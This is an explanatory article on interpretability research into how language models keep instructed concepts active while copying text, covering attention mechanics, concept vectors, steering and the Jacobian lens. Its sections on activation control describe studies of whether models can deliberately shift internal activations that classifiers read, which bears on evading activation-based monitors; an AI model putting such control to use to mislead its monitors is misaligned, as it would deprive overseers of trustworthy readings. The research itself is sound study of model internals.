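# How Language Models Keep Salient Concepts Active While They Write

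## What does it mean for a language model to keep a concept in attention?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, and found a measurable trace of aquariums in its internal activity. The trace was weaker, though still slightly above zero, when he instructed the model not to think about aquariums. He found much the same difference when he replaced the instruction with the prospect of a reward or a punishment.

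The copied sentence has nothing to do with aquariums, so the trace must come from the prompt. Something in the model must also make the trace stronger in one case than in the other, but nobody has yet identified it. Describing the candidates requires some terms for how language models work internally.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It adds that token to the text and predicts again from the longer text. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes "crookedly" as a series of tokens ending with "ook" and "edly". Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Jurafsky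 and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard architecture for large language models.

A transformer is a stack of layers; GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 of them. At every token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. Each layer reads from the vector, computes something, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It starts out encoding little more than which token is at that position, and after the last layer the model uses it to predict the next token. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones,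 which leaves room for layers to store different information along different directions. That information stays there until a later layer cancels it. Researchers call internal vectors like these activations.

Each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately, and an attention mechanism, which moves information between positions. In one of the sentences Lindsey used, "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly," the residual stream at "clock" starts out with information about that token alone. If it later contains information about aquariums, attention must have brought it there, either directly from the word in the prompt or through positions in between.

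### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel (eight in the original transformer). Suppose the model has just written "clock" at position $i$. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream there and $x_j$ the residual stream at an earlier position $j$.

The head first multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$, fixed during training, to get the query, a short vector that encodes what information would be useful at this position. It multiplies each $x_j$ by a second matrix, $W_K$, to get that position's key, which encodes what information is available there. In the original transformer, queries and keys had 64 entries each, while vectors in the residual stream had 512, so each query or key summarizes only part of the vector it comes from.

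The head then scores each position by comparing its key with the query:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. The key has $d_k$ entries, so if it has 64, the head divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. Without that division, scores would tend to grow with the number of entries, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave almost no signal for training.

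A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}$$

For instance, if three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the third score rises from 0 to 2, the weights become about 42, 16 and 42 per cent. The first position loses more than a third of its weight, although its key has not changed, because the weights must add up to 100 per cent.

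Finally, the head multiplies each $x_j$ by a third matrix, $W_V$, to get that position's value. It takes the weighted average of these values, multiplies it by an output matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at "clock". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares this to a memory searched by content. The weights pick out the addresses that match a request, and the output is a blend of what those addresses hold.

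Elhage and colleagues point out that the query-and-key half of a head determines where it copies from, and the value-and-output half separately determines what it copies. They call these halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The trace of aquariums at "clock" could therefore grow either because a head puts more weight on a position that holds the concept, or because it puts the same weight there and copies a stronger version.

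A token can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, because the model sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives those positions zero weight. In the aquarium prompt, the thinking word (the word that the model should or should not think about) comes after the quotation of the sentence to copy. The model's own copy of the sentence comes later still, so it can contain information about the thinking word, but the quoted words cannot.

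### Measuring whether a concept is present

To look for aquariums in the residual stream, one needs to know what aquariums look like there. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words, averaged those recordings, and subtracted the average:

$$c_{\text{aquariums}} = h_{\text{aquariums}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h_b$$

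The subtraction removes what all the requests share, such as a question and an upcoming reply. The result is a concept vector, a direction that represents aquariums in particular.

The next step is to compare that direction with the activations at each token of the copied sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(h, c) = \frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

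Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A raw value means little alone, so Lindsey also compared the same activations with the concept vectors of unrelated control words and checked whether the similarity was higher for aquariums. Because the measure divides by the length of the activation, it depends on how large a share of the activation lies along the concept vector. If other content doubles the activation's length but leaves the aquarium component unchanged, the cosine falls by half.

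Lindsey warns that a concept vector may carry meanings besides the intended one. He makes his recordings when the model is about to discuss the word, so the vector for "aquariums" may partly reflect a readiness to talk about them.

A high cosine shows that a pattern is there. It leaves open whether anything in the model depends on the pattern, and to find that out researchers have to interfere:

- Ablation removes a component or a direction. If deleting the aquarium direction from the residual stream changes what the model goes on to do, the model was using it.
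- Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. One could run the model with "think" and again with "don't think", move a single activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the trace of aquariums rises.
- Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activations. Lindsey calls his version concept injection; when he added the vector for "ocean" while asking Opus 4.1 whether it noticed an injected thought, the model denied it and went on to remark that the ocean was calm.

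### Attention weights, active concepts and saliency maps

Loose talk of a model "paying attention" to something runs together several quantities that can come apart.

The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ above each belong to one head at one position, and a large weight does not necessarily mean much. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token of a text frequently gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models, although that token carries very little information. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) account for the mismatch by multiplying the attention weight by the size of the copied vector relative to the output and by the cosine between the two. A position with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its vector is tiny or at right angles to the output, and it can work against the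 output if the cosine is negative. They tested the product by deleting tokens in order of rank and measuring how much the predictions of four models suffered. The product identified the important tokens better than the attention weights did.

An active concept is a pattern in the residual stream that can persist over many positions, regardless of what any single attention head does. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, show why attention weights are a poor measure of this pattern. They had Llama-3.1-8B write about a topic without mentioning a related concept, and trained simple classifiers to detect that concept from the activations. The forbidden concept stayed easy to detect, yet average attention to its tokens was slightly lower than when the prompt explicitly called for the concept, although a few heads in the middle layers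 attended to it more. Heads may also pick up a concept from other positions that already encode it, which a measure of attention to the original word would miss.

Researchers use saliency maps to explain a model's output after the fact. A map scores each input word by how much it contributed to a particular prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe three families of methods. Occlusion methods blank out a word and measure how far the model's score for its prediction drops. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the score would respond to a small change in the word's vector, and some then multiply the result by the vector itself. Propagation methods start from the score and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, to the input words.

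Bastings and Filippova prefer saliency methods to attention weights for finding which words mattered, because saliency methods typically take the whole computation into account, while an attention weight describes only one point in it. Jain and Wallace had started this debate by showing that one could often substitute quite different attention weights without changing a model's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not make the weights useless as explanations. Most of that evidence came from small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so it applies only loosely to transformers.

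As Opus 4.1 writes the word "clock" in the copied sentence, the concept of aquariums is active in the middle layers but fades to its background level by the final layer. A saliency map for "clock" would therefore probably give "aquariums" a score near zero.

Unlike all of these, salience is a property that the model itself would compute and use. A piece of text has high salience if some part of the network has computed from the context that other positions should draw on it and stored that result in the activations, and if attention heads respond to the stored result. Unlike a saliency map, which a researcher makes, salience would operate in the network whether or not anyone looked. Ramnauth and Scassellati instead use the word for a researcher's measurement, the classifier's output when the prompt forbids a concept minus its output when the prompt leaves the concept out. That difference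 can show that a concept is active, but a concept could be active without the model having marked anything as worth attending to.

### Lindsey's hypothesis

Lindsey is not surprised that some trace of aquariums turns up in the copied sentence. Some heads probably spread a little attention over everything that came before, and so carry a bit of every word forward, including words the model should ignore. The difference between the two prompts is harder to explain, because both contain the word "aquariums" and differ only in whether the instruction is positive or negative.

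He suggests that a circuit, a group of components that together carry out one computation, estimates how "attention-worthy" a token or sentence is. The circuit stores this estimate along a particular direction in the keys, which makes attention heads attend more or less to that token or sentence. We can call this stored estimate a salience tag.

The tag's location matters. The obvious place is the word "aquariums" itself, since heads that attended more to that position would copy more of the concept from it. In Lindsey's example, the tag is on the tokens of the sentence that the model is about to write. Those positions contain no information about aquariums until a head copies it there, so this version needs a further step to explain why the concept gets stronger.

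Lindsey took the near-identical effect of incentives as a sign that the tagging might be fairly general. He suspected that it had developed for the more ordinary job of talking about a topic when someone asks for it or rewards it, and that silently "thinking about" a word uses the same machinery. He offered this as speculation and said he was deliberately favoring the simplest explanation that would fit. His experiment recorded residual streams but did not examine any head's keys or attention weights. He also raised a less exciting possibility, that the paper's results as a whole come from separate circuits that each do one narrow thing.

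The paper first appeared online in 2025. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has since reported a similar effect of instructions, using a different way of reading activations. The circuit behind the effect is still unknown, and there may not be one. If there is, it could use one kind of tag for instructions, rewards and prohibitions, or each of these could have its own mechanism. It is unclear how to tell these two possibilities apart, since either could leave the same trace of aquariums in the residual stream.

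## Can a model hold an unrelated word in mind while it copies a sentence?

All the Claude models that Lindsey tested represented an unrelated word more strongly when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to. Researchers have since found similar effects in models from other developers. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from a model preparing to write about the word, or why the word's representation fades before the last layer in some models but not in others.

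### The copying experiment

Lindsey's prompt starts with the word "Write" and a sentence in quotation marks, then continues, "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence. Don't write anything else." For the comparison, he changed only "Think" to "Don't think".

He drew the sentence at random from a list of 50 that includes "The book fell open to page 217," and the thinking word from a list of 50 that includes milk, denim, xylophones, sadness and secrecy. The two can be related, because bread, snow, lightning and memories are on the word list and also appear in the sentences. A related pair should raise the similarity under both instructions, though, so it would not explain a difference between them.

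Lindsey used the concept vectors described above. For comparison, he made vectors the same way for another 100 control words, including zebras, glue and cathedrals.

He first looked at 16 random pairs of word and sentence, at a layer about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. On average the trace was stronger under "think", but it jumped at some tokens and stayed low at others, and he saw no obvious pattern in where it jumped. If a salience tag marked every token of the sentence equally, we might expect the trace to rise more evenly, although heads could still respond to the tag more at some tokens than at others.

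Lindsey then averaged over the tokens of each sentence and compared layers and models. He tested nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, as well as unreleased versions trained to avoid refusals. In every model, the representation of the thinking word was above baseline under "think" and stronger than under "don't think". In most models, it was also above baseline under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed near the final layers. This is an example of directed modulation, in which an instruction about what to hold in mind changes how strongly a model represents a concept.

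The older and less capable models typically had the larger gap, so holding a word in mind on instruction does not seem to require an especially capable model. In the paper's other experiments, by contrast, such as noticing an injected concept, Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey warns that the models he tested differ in many ways besides capability, so it is hard to tell what causes any difference between them. He also used only one or a few wordings for each experiment, and the results may depend on the wording.

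By the last layer, from which a model predicts the next token, the trace had returned to baseline in Opus 4.1 and other recent models but was still above baseline in the Claude 3 models. Lindsey reads the remaining trace in the older models as a "motor impulse", a slight push towards saying the word. He regards the representation in Opus 4.1 as silent because it has effectively no influence on what the model writes.

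### The same task in other models

Kowalski and colleagues ran a broader version of the experiment in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026). Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues summarize the results in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026). Almost every model made a concept easier to detect in its activations when the researchers told it to think about the concept while copying a sentence. When they told it not to, the concept was about as easy to detect as if nobody had mentioned it.

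The first result agrees with Lindsey's, apart from any exceptions implied by "almost". The second seems to conflict with his finding that most models keep some trace of a word they should not think about, but the two studies made different comparisons. Lindsey compared the thinking word with other words in the same activations, while Kowalski and colleagues compared the same concept between prompts that mention it and prompts that leave it out.

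Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, read the activations of Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0, which can both write text and generate images, without using a concept vector. They took the residual stream at one token of the copied sentence, adjusted its average and spread to suit a different layer, and put it in place of the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model's own image generator then drew a picture from the altered request. They counted a trial only if the model had copied the sentence almost exactly.

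In one example, Show-o2 was told to think about a bicycle while it copied a sentence. All three pictures generated from its layer 25 (of 28) representation at the word "the" in the copy showed a bicycle, and none did under a different instruction. Using pictures avoids a problem with concept vectors, which may partly encode a readiness to discuss the word. A single example shows that the effect can occur but is little evidence of how often it does.

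The effect also appears while a model is processing a picture of something else. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They had a model write "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of an object, and told it to imagine a second object, told it not to think about that object, or gave no further instruction. For example, the model might write that a photo shows a dog after being told to imagine a pizza. They repeated this for 150 concepts and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the concept vector, averaged over the sentence.

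At layers 37 to 61, the similarity was higher under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95 to 99 per cent of the concepts. For an unrelated third concept, it was higher under "imagine" in 35 to 59 per cent of cases, so neither instruction had a consistent advantage. The instruction to imagine something therefore did not simply make all concepts more active.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also made concept vectors from pictures, using activations from the positions where the model processes the image. With these vectors, "imagine" scored higher than "think about" for 85 to 93 per cent of concepts at layers 37 to 53. This is further evidence that the trace includes more than a readiness to say the word, since the model is not about to reply at the image positions. The percentages count the concepts that differed in the expected direction and do not measure the size of the difference.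 Some of the difference could also come from "imagine" being a stronger instruction than "think about".

### Could the trace come from preparing to write about the word?

A model about to write about aquariums presumably represents them strongly. Lindsey raises this as an objection to an earlier experiment in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), and acknowledges that it applies to his own experiment to some extent.

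Li and colleagues borrowed a method called neurofeedback, in which people see a score computed from their own brain activity and learn to change it. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Each model saw up to 256 example sentences about moral or immoral behavior, with a label of 0 or 1 after each one. The labels came from the model's own activations. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens to get a vector $\bar{h}$, and measured how far it extended along a chosen direction $w$:

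$$a = w \cdot \bar{h}$$

The label was 1 if $a$ was above the median and 0 if below. The researchers then told the model to imitate one of the two labels in its next reply, without telling it which direction $w$ they had chosen. In some runs, $w$ was the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. In others, it was a principal component, one of a series of directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them.

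The experiment had two versions. In the explicit version, the model wrote a sentence of its own. In the implicit version, the researchers supplied a random sentence as the reply and measured the activations on that, so the wording could not account for a difference between the labels. They expressed the difference as an effect size called Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_1$ and $\bar{a}_0$ are the average values of $a$ when the model has to imitate label 1 and label 0, and $s$ is the standard deviation, the typical spread of the values around their average. A $d$ of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart.

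Models could shift their activations in both versions, but the effect was much smaller in the implicit one, and close to zero in the early layers. The effect generally grew with more examples, deeper layers and larger models. The moral direction was the easiest to shift. Prompts that targeted one of the tested principal components among the first 32 moved that component more than they moved the average direction, but prompts that targeted the 128th or 512th moved their target less. Li and colleagues conclude that models can control only a small part of what their activations encode.

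Lindsey objects that the prompt tells the model to produce a sentence similar in meaning to the ones with a given label. If those sentences are about helping strangers, the model may begin to prepare another. Its activations could reflect this preparation even after the researchers replace its reply with a sentence about something else. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *In-Context Neurofeedback*.

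A simpler problem with the explicit version is that the model can succeed by choosing the right words. Baldelli and colleagues tested this by having a model write sentences to raise or lower a score computed from its own or another model's activations. Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points on a 100-point scale, but it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it evidently did not need special access to the activations.

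The copying experiment answers the objection better for Opus 4.1 than for the Claude 3 models. Lindsey told the models exactly what to write, so they had no sentence about aquariums to prepare. Opus 4.1 showed no remaining tendency to say the word at the last layer, which supports his interpretation. The Claude 3 models did show one, so their trace could still be partly a tendency to write about aquariums that doesn't affect the output.

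Even in Opus 4.1, the trace in the middle layers may come from the mechanism that normally prepares the model to discuss a topic, as Lindsey suspects. That explanation would weaken the case for a separate ability to hold a thought, but it fits his hypothesis about tagging.

### Can a model do it without knowing the concept?

A stricter test is to fix the sentence and hide what the researchers are measuring. Aoki and colleagues told four Llama and Qwen models to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and to score as high as they could. The score came from a classifier that read sentiment, moral acceptability or truth from the activations, but the models saw only a number between 0 and 100. When the classifier read sentiment, for example, positive-looking activations scored high in some sessions and low in others. A model that could control its activations should have moved them in opposite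 directions in the two cases.

Aoki and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons. Half of the comparisons were of the model's activations, and half were of its judgment of the sentence, such as whether it was positive or negative. All the effects were small, with $d$ below 0.5 for the activations. The significant results were also unevenly spread, with 24 of the 45 coming from the sentiment task and 19 from Qwen3-8B alone.

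Baldelli and colleagues ran a similar test on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They inserted the same sentence as the model's reply for 30 turns and scored the model's activations using 42 measures. On their scale, 100 points covers almost the whole range in ordinary sentences. They compared models that had to raise the score with models that had to lower it, after subtracting the effect of seeing random scores. Qwen3.5-27B showed the largest difference, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

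These weak results are consistent with the copying experiment because the tasks differ. In the copying experiment, the prompt contains the word "aquariums", and attention heads can copy information from it. A model given only a score has to work out what raises the score, and the text may contain no word from which a head could copy the right concept. If directed modulation works by drawing more strongly on something already in the context, it should be much weaker when the model is given only a score.

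Baldelli and colleagues told the models how the score worked in half of the sessions, but this did not change the effect in the two Qwen models. However, only six of the 42 measures corresponded to a familiar concept, such as sentiment or truth. Most of the others were directions or geometric properties with no everyday name, so describing them gave the model little to hold in mind.

### Why does the trace fade by the last layer?

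Lindsey suggests that more capable models may be more confident about the next token, and that their representation of it outweighs everything else in the last layers. Cosine similarity would then fall even if the concept had not changed, because it measures the concept's share of the whole activation. If the part along the aquarium direction keeps a length of 2 while the rest of the vector grows from 10 to 40, the cosine falls from about 0.20 to 0.05.

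The last layers could also remove the concept by adding a vector that points the opposite way. To tell whether they cancelled the concept or other content outweighed it, one would have to measure the length of the aquarium part directly, which would shrink only if a later layer cancelled it. Both would affect the model's output similarly, since most language models rescale the final vector to a standard size before predicting from it.

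Li and colleagues found a comparable drop in Llama-3.1-8B. The shift along the moral direction grew over the layers, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last layer, which they take as a sign that this layer actively erases the shift. Their measure is somewhat better suited to showing erasure, because $a$ does not shrink when unrelated content makes the vector longer. However, $d$ also depends on the spread $s$, so it would fall if the values of $a$ became more variable at the last layer.

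The fading may not be specific to instructions about what to think. Braun and colleagues asked Show-o2 questions such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on, which it can answer without writing "elephant". They did not tell it to avoid naming the animal. From the activations just before the answer, the image generator drew the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. When the object's name appeared in an ordinary sentence, the generator could draw it from that word at both layers, so the method still worked at layer 27. Concepts that the model is not about to name may tend to fade as it selects its next token.

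In the vision-language experiment, by contrast, the advantage of "imagine" lasted until layer 61. The layer numbers fit Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers and is the main model in the paper by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues. This lasting advantage looks more like the result for the Claude 3 models than the one for Opus 4.1, although an advantage could hold for nearly every concept and still be very small.

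Confidence is a less convincing explanation for why the older and newer Claude models differ, because copying a sentence from the prompt is easy and even a small model should be almost certain of each word after the first few. If confidence suppresses the trace of the thinking word, the trace should last longer at tokens that are harder to predict. Testing this within a single model would avoid the many other differences between Claude models.

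## What else can a model hold or compute silently on instruction?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can work out 3² − 2 while it copies a sentence about a painting, and researchers have found both the intermediate nine and the final seven in its activations. Concept vectors are awkward for finding such results because researchers must decide in advance which concept to look for. Wes Gurnee and colleagues, an Anthropic team that includes Lindsey, instead used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. They introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

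### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose we change the residual stream at some layer by a tiny amount. How does the residual stream after the last layer change? Both vectors have many entries, so the answer is a table with a row for each entry of the final vector and a column for each entry of the earlier one. Each cell gives the rate at which one entry changes with the other. Such a table is a Jacobian matrix:

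$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $\ell$ and $t$ are the layer and position of the change, and $t'$ is the position where we measure its effect. The position $t'$ can be the same as $t$ or any later one, since attention carries information forward.

These rates differ from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues computed them for a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, similar to those that models learn from in pretraining, and averaged over the texts and over the positions within them:

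$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, which gives one fixed matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by this matrix gives a rough estimate of what the activation typically contributes to the final residual stream, at its own position or a later one.

The model already has a way of turning a final residual stream into words. It rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The lens uses the same two steps:

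$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

This gives every token a score, and researchers sort the scores and look at the top of the list.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is also a direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector, that corresponds to one token. Researchers can ablate these directions, steer with them, or swap one for another. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

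Averaging over texts separates a model's general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one text. In a quiz where "orange" is option B, for example, strengthening the representation of oranges makes the model more likely to write "B". In another text, it might make "juice" more likely. Such effects mostly average out over many texts, while the tendency to make "orange" itself more likely remains. A lens made from only ten texts already did better than the older methods, perhaps because each text contributes many positions to the average.

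The best known of those older methods is the logit lens, which leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the last two steps directly to the activation. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well near the end of the model but poorly in earlier layers, where the same information may lie along different directions. *J-Space* (2026), an article published on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, using the text "the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24.

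Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. It predicts that output better than the J-lens does, but this makes it worse at showing intermediate steps. In one prompt that required Sonnet 4.5 to think of Mars and then its color, the tuned lens's top word was "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

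### The J-space and its layers

There are more J-lens vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of positive multiples of at most $k$ J-lens vectors, with $k$ usually no more than 25. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors improve the reconstruction of an activation by more than random directions would.

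The J-space part of an activation is the point in this set nearest to the activation. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. The J-space is the set itself, not a place in the network or a range of layers, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the name for the layers where the lens works best.

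In Sonnet 4.5, those layers run from about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. The lists are mostly noise in earlier layers and show the next token in later ones. These boundaries could reflect where the lens works rather than anything about the model, so the team also ran a test without it. They replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' starting vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The model's processing does seem to change there, though the test provides no evidence about the upper boundary.

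### Three silent tasks

In the first task, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." They applied the lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word over a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. At other layers, the list included words for the activity, such as "thinking", "imagery" and "focused". In the last few layers, the list switched to "edly", the next token. The trace of the thinking word in Opus 4.1 similarly faded by the last layer.

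The second task was to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At "ook", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The logit lens also showed "nine" followed by "seven", so this finding does not depend on the Jacobian.

Neither number is in the prompt, so attention heads cannot have copied them from the instruction. Some part of the model had to do the arithmetic. A salience tag on the instruction might help explain why the model uses the instruction while copying, but it would not explain the arithmetic.

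It is also unclear where the calculation happened. The model may have done it at "ook", or it may have solved the problem layer by layer at the end of the instruction while attention heads copied each result to "ook" as it became available. In both cases, "nine" would appear before "seven" at "ook". One could check by preventing "ook" from attending to any earlier position in the layers after "nine" appears. If "seven" still appeared, the model must have finished the calculation at "ook".

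For the third task, the model silently counted the characters in each line of a passage as it read. At the break after a 40-character line, the list went from "lines" and "length" in early layers to "forty" in intermediate ones. Nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and "fifty" also appeared, which suggests that the count was approximate.

These are single examples, so the team also ran many trials of each kind of task. For the first two, they counted a trial as a success if the target word reached the top of the list at any layer and any position. This is a generous criterion, since a sentence of ten tokens measured at 25 layers offers 250 chances. But the success rate was close to zero without an instruction and substantial with an instruction to focus, so chance cannot explain much of the result. In a separate experiment that required only a place in the top five, the answer to a silent arithmetic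 problem appeared in 95 per cent of trials.

The prompts without an instruction did not mention the target, so this comparison includes the effect of merely mentioning it, which is large. For counting, the team measured how often a number at the top of the list matched the true length of the line. In Opus 4.5, this ranged from 14 to 56 per cent depending on how they worded the instruction.

Larger models tended to succeed more often when instructed to focus. This is compatible with Lindsey's finding that the gap between "think" and "don't think" was largest in older and less capable models, because he measured the difference between two instructions and this result is the success rate under one. Larger models may also be better at arithmetic and counting, which would raise their scores on two of the three tasks even if they were no better at holding something in mind on instruction.

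The lists alone do not show that the model used "nine" to get to "seven". The closest evidence comes from Opus 4.5 answering an ordinary arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21 at the top, then 42, then 49. Activation patching confirmed that these values mattered to the calculation at the same depths. But the model was about to write the answer in that case, and the same may not hold when it calculates while copying something else.

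### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

An instruction could change how the model represents the text in front of it, or it could leave that alone and add something. To find out which, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a piece of code in JavaScript, a programming language, and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, another one. They then took two measurements at the tokens of the code:

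- how strongly the activations pointed along the J-lens vectors for words that name the property, such as "python";
- how far they extended along a second direction, which separates real Python from other code.

They made the second direction much as Lindsey made his concept vectors, but from real examples of each kind of code. They also removed its J-space part so that the two measurements would not overlap. Such a direction is a linear probe, a simple detector for one property.

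They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 texts in each category. For instance, they told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. Across the four categories, the instruction typically raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations, while the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Texts that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations.

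Conversely, a sentence that was in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the list. The model can therefore represent a sentence's tense without being disposed to name it, and it can also be disposed to name a tense the sentence does not have.

So the instruction seems to add a label without making the model process JavaScript as if it were Python. By analogy, a model that thinks about aquariums while it copies a sentence about a clock probably still processes the sentence as one about a clock. This would help explain why models can copy text accurately while holding something else in mind.

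Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes further and states that Claude has trouble changing patterns outside the J-space on request. The experiment supports this only for the properties it tested, which are unusually hard to change through imagination. For example, the probe for capital letters is based on real differences in spelling, and no instruction can alter the tokens the model is reading. An instruction might still change other patterns outside the J-space that these probes would not detect, such as associations with an imagined object.

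### Why the lens and the cosine can disagree

Lindsey measured the similarity between an activation and a whole concept vector, but most of a concept vector lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors by his method and split each into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance (here, the squared length). For a concept vector of length 1, that gives a J-space part of length about $\sqrt{0.0625} = 0.25$ and a remainder of length about 0.97.

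Suppose an activation has length 40 and no component along the concept vector for "aquarium". An instruction then adds a vector of length 4. If the added vector points along the whole concept vector, the cosine similarity rises to about 0.10. If it points only along the J-space part, the similarity rises to about 0.025, although "aquarium" may now be at the top of the lens's output. If it points only along the remainder, the similarity rises to almost 0.10, but the lens's output would hardly change.

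The two measures also summarize a sentence differently. Lindsey averaged over all its tokens, so a strong trace at one token would raise his result only a little. With the lens, a trial counted as a success if the concept reached the top of the list even once. The lens also ranks words against each other, so a concept can drop down the list just because others become stronger.

The small J-space part matters more than its size suggests, at least for what the model reports. In one experiment, the team had the model think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token position, they replaced the item's representation with another item's. When they swapped only the J-space parts of the two concept vectors, the new item appeared in the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped only the remainders, with both changes scaled to the same size,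 it did so in 5 per cent.

Repeating the aquarium experiment with the J-space and the remainder measured separately could test whether the instruction changes only the J-space. If so, the similarity to the remainder should be the same under "think" and "don't think". A difference would mean that the instruction changes more than the words the model is disposed to say.

This would also bear on Lindsey's concern that his vectors may partly reflect a readiness to talk about a word. The J-lens cannot settle that, because it finds directions by their tendency to make the model say something. But that tendency can depend heavily on the situation. When the team added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to a prompt about implanted thoughts, the model did not write the word until it reported what it had noticed.

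### What the lens misses

The lens can only list single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that "blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The lens could miss "xylophones", one of Lindsey's thinking words, if a model's vocabulary splits it into several tokens, though a concept vector would still work. The team built a variant for longer words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word. This variant handles longer words better, but it sometimes skips to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

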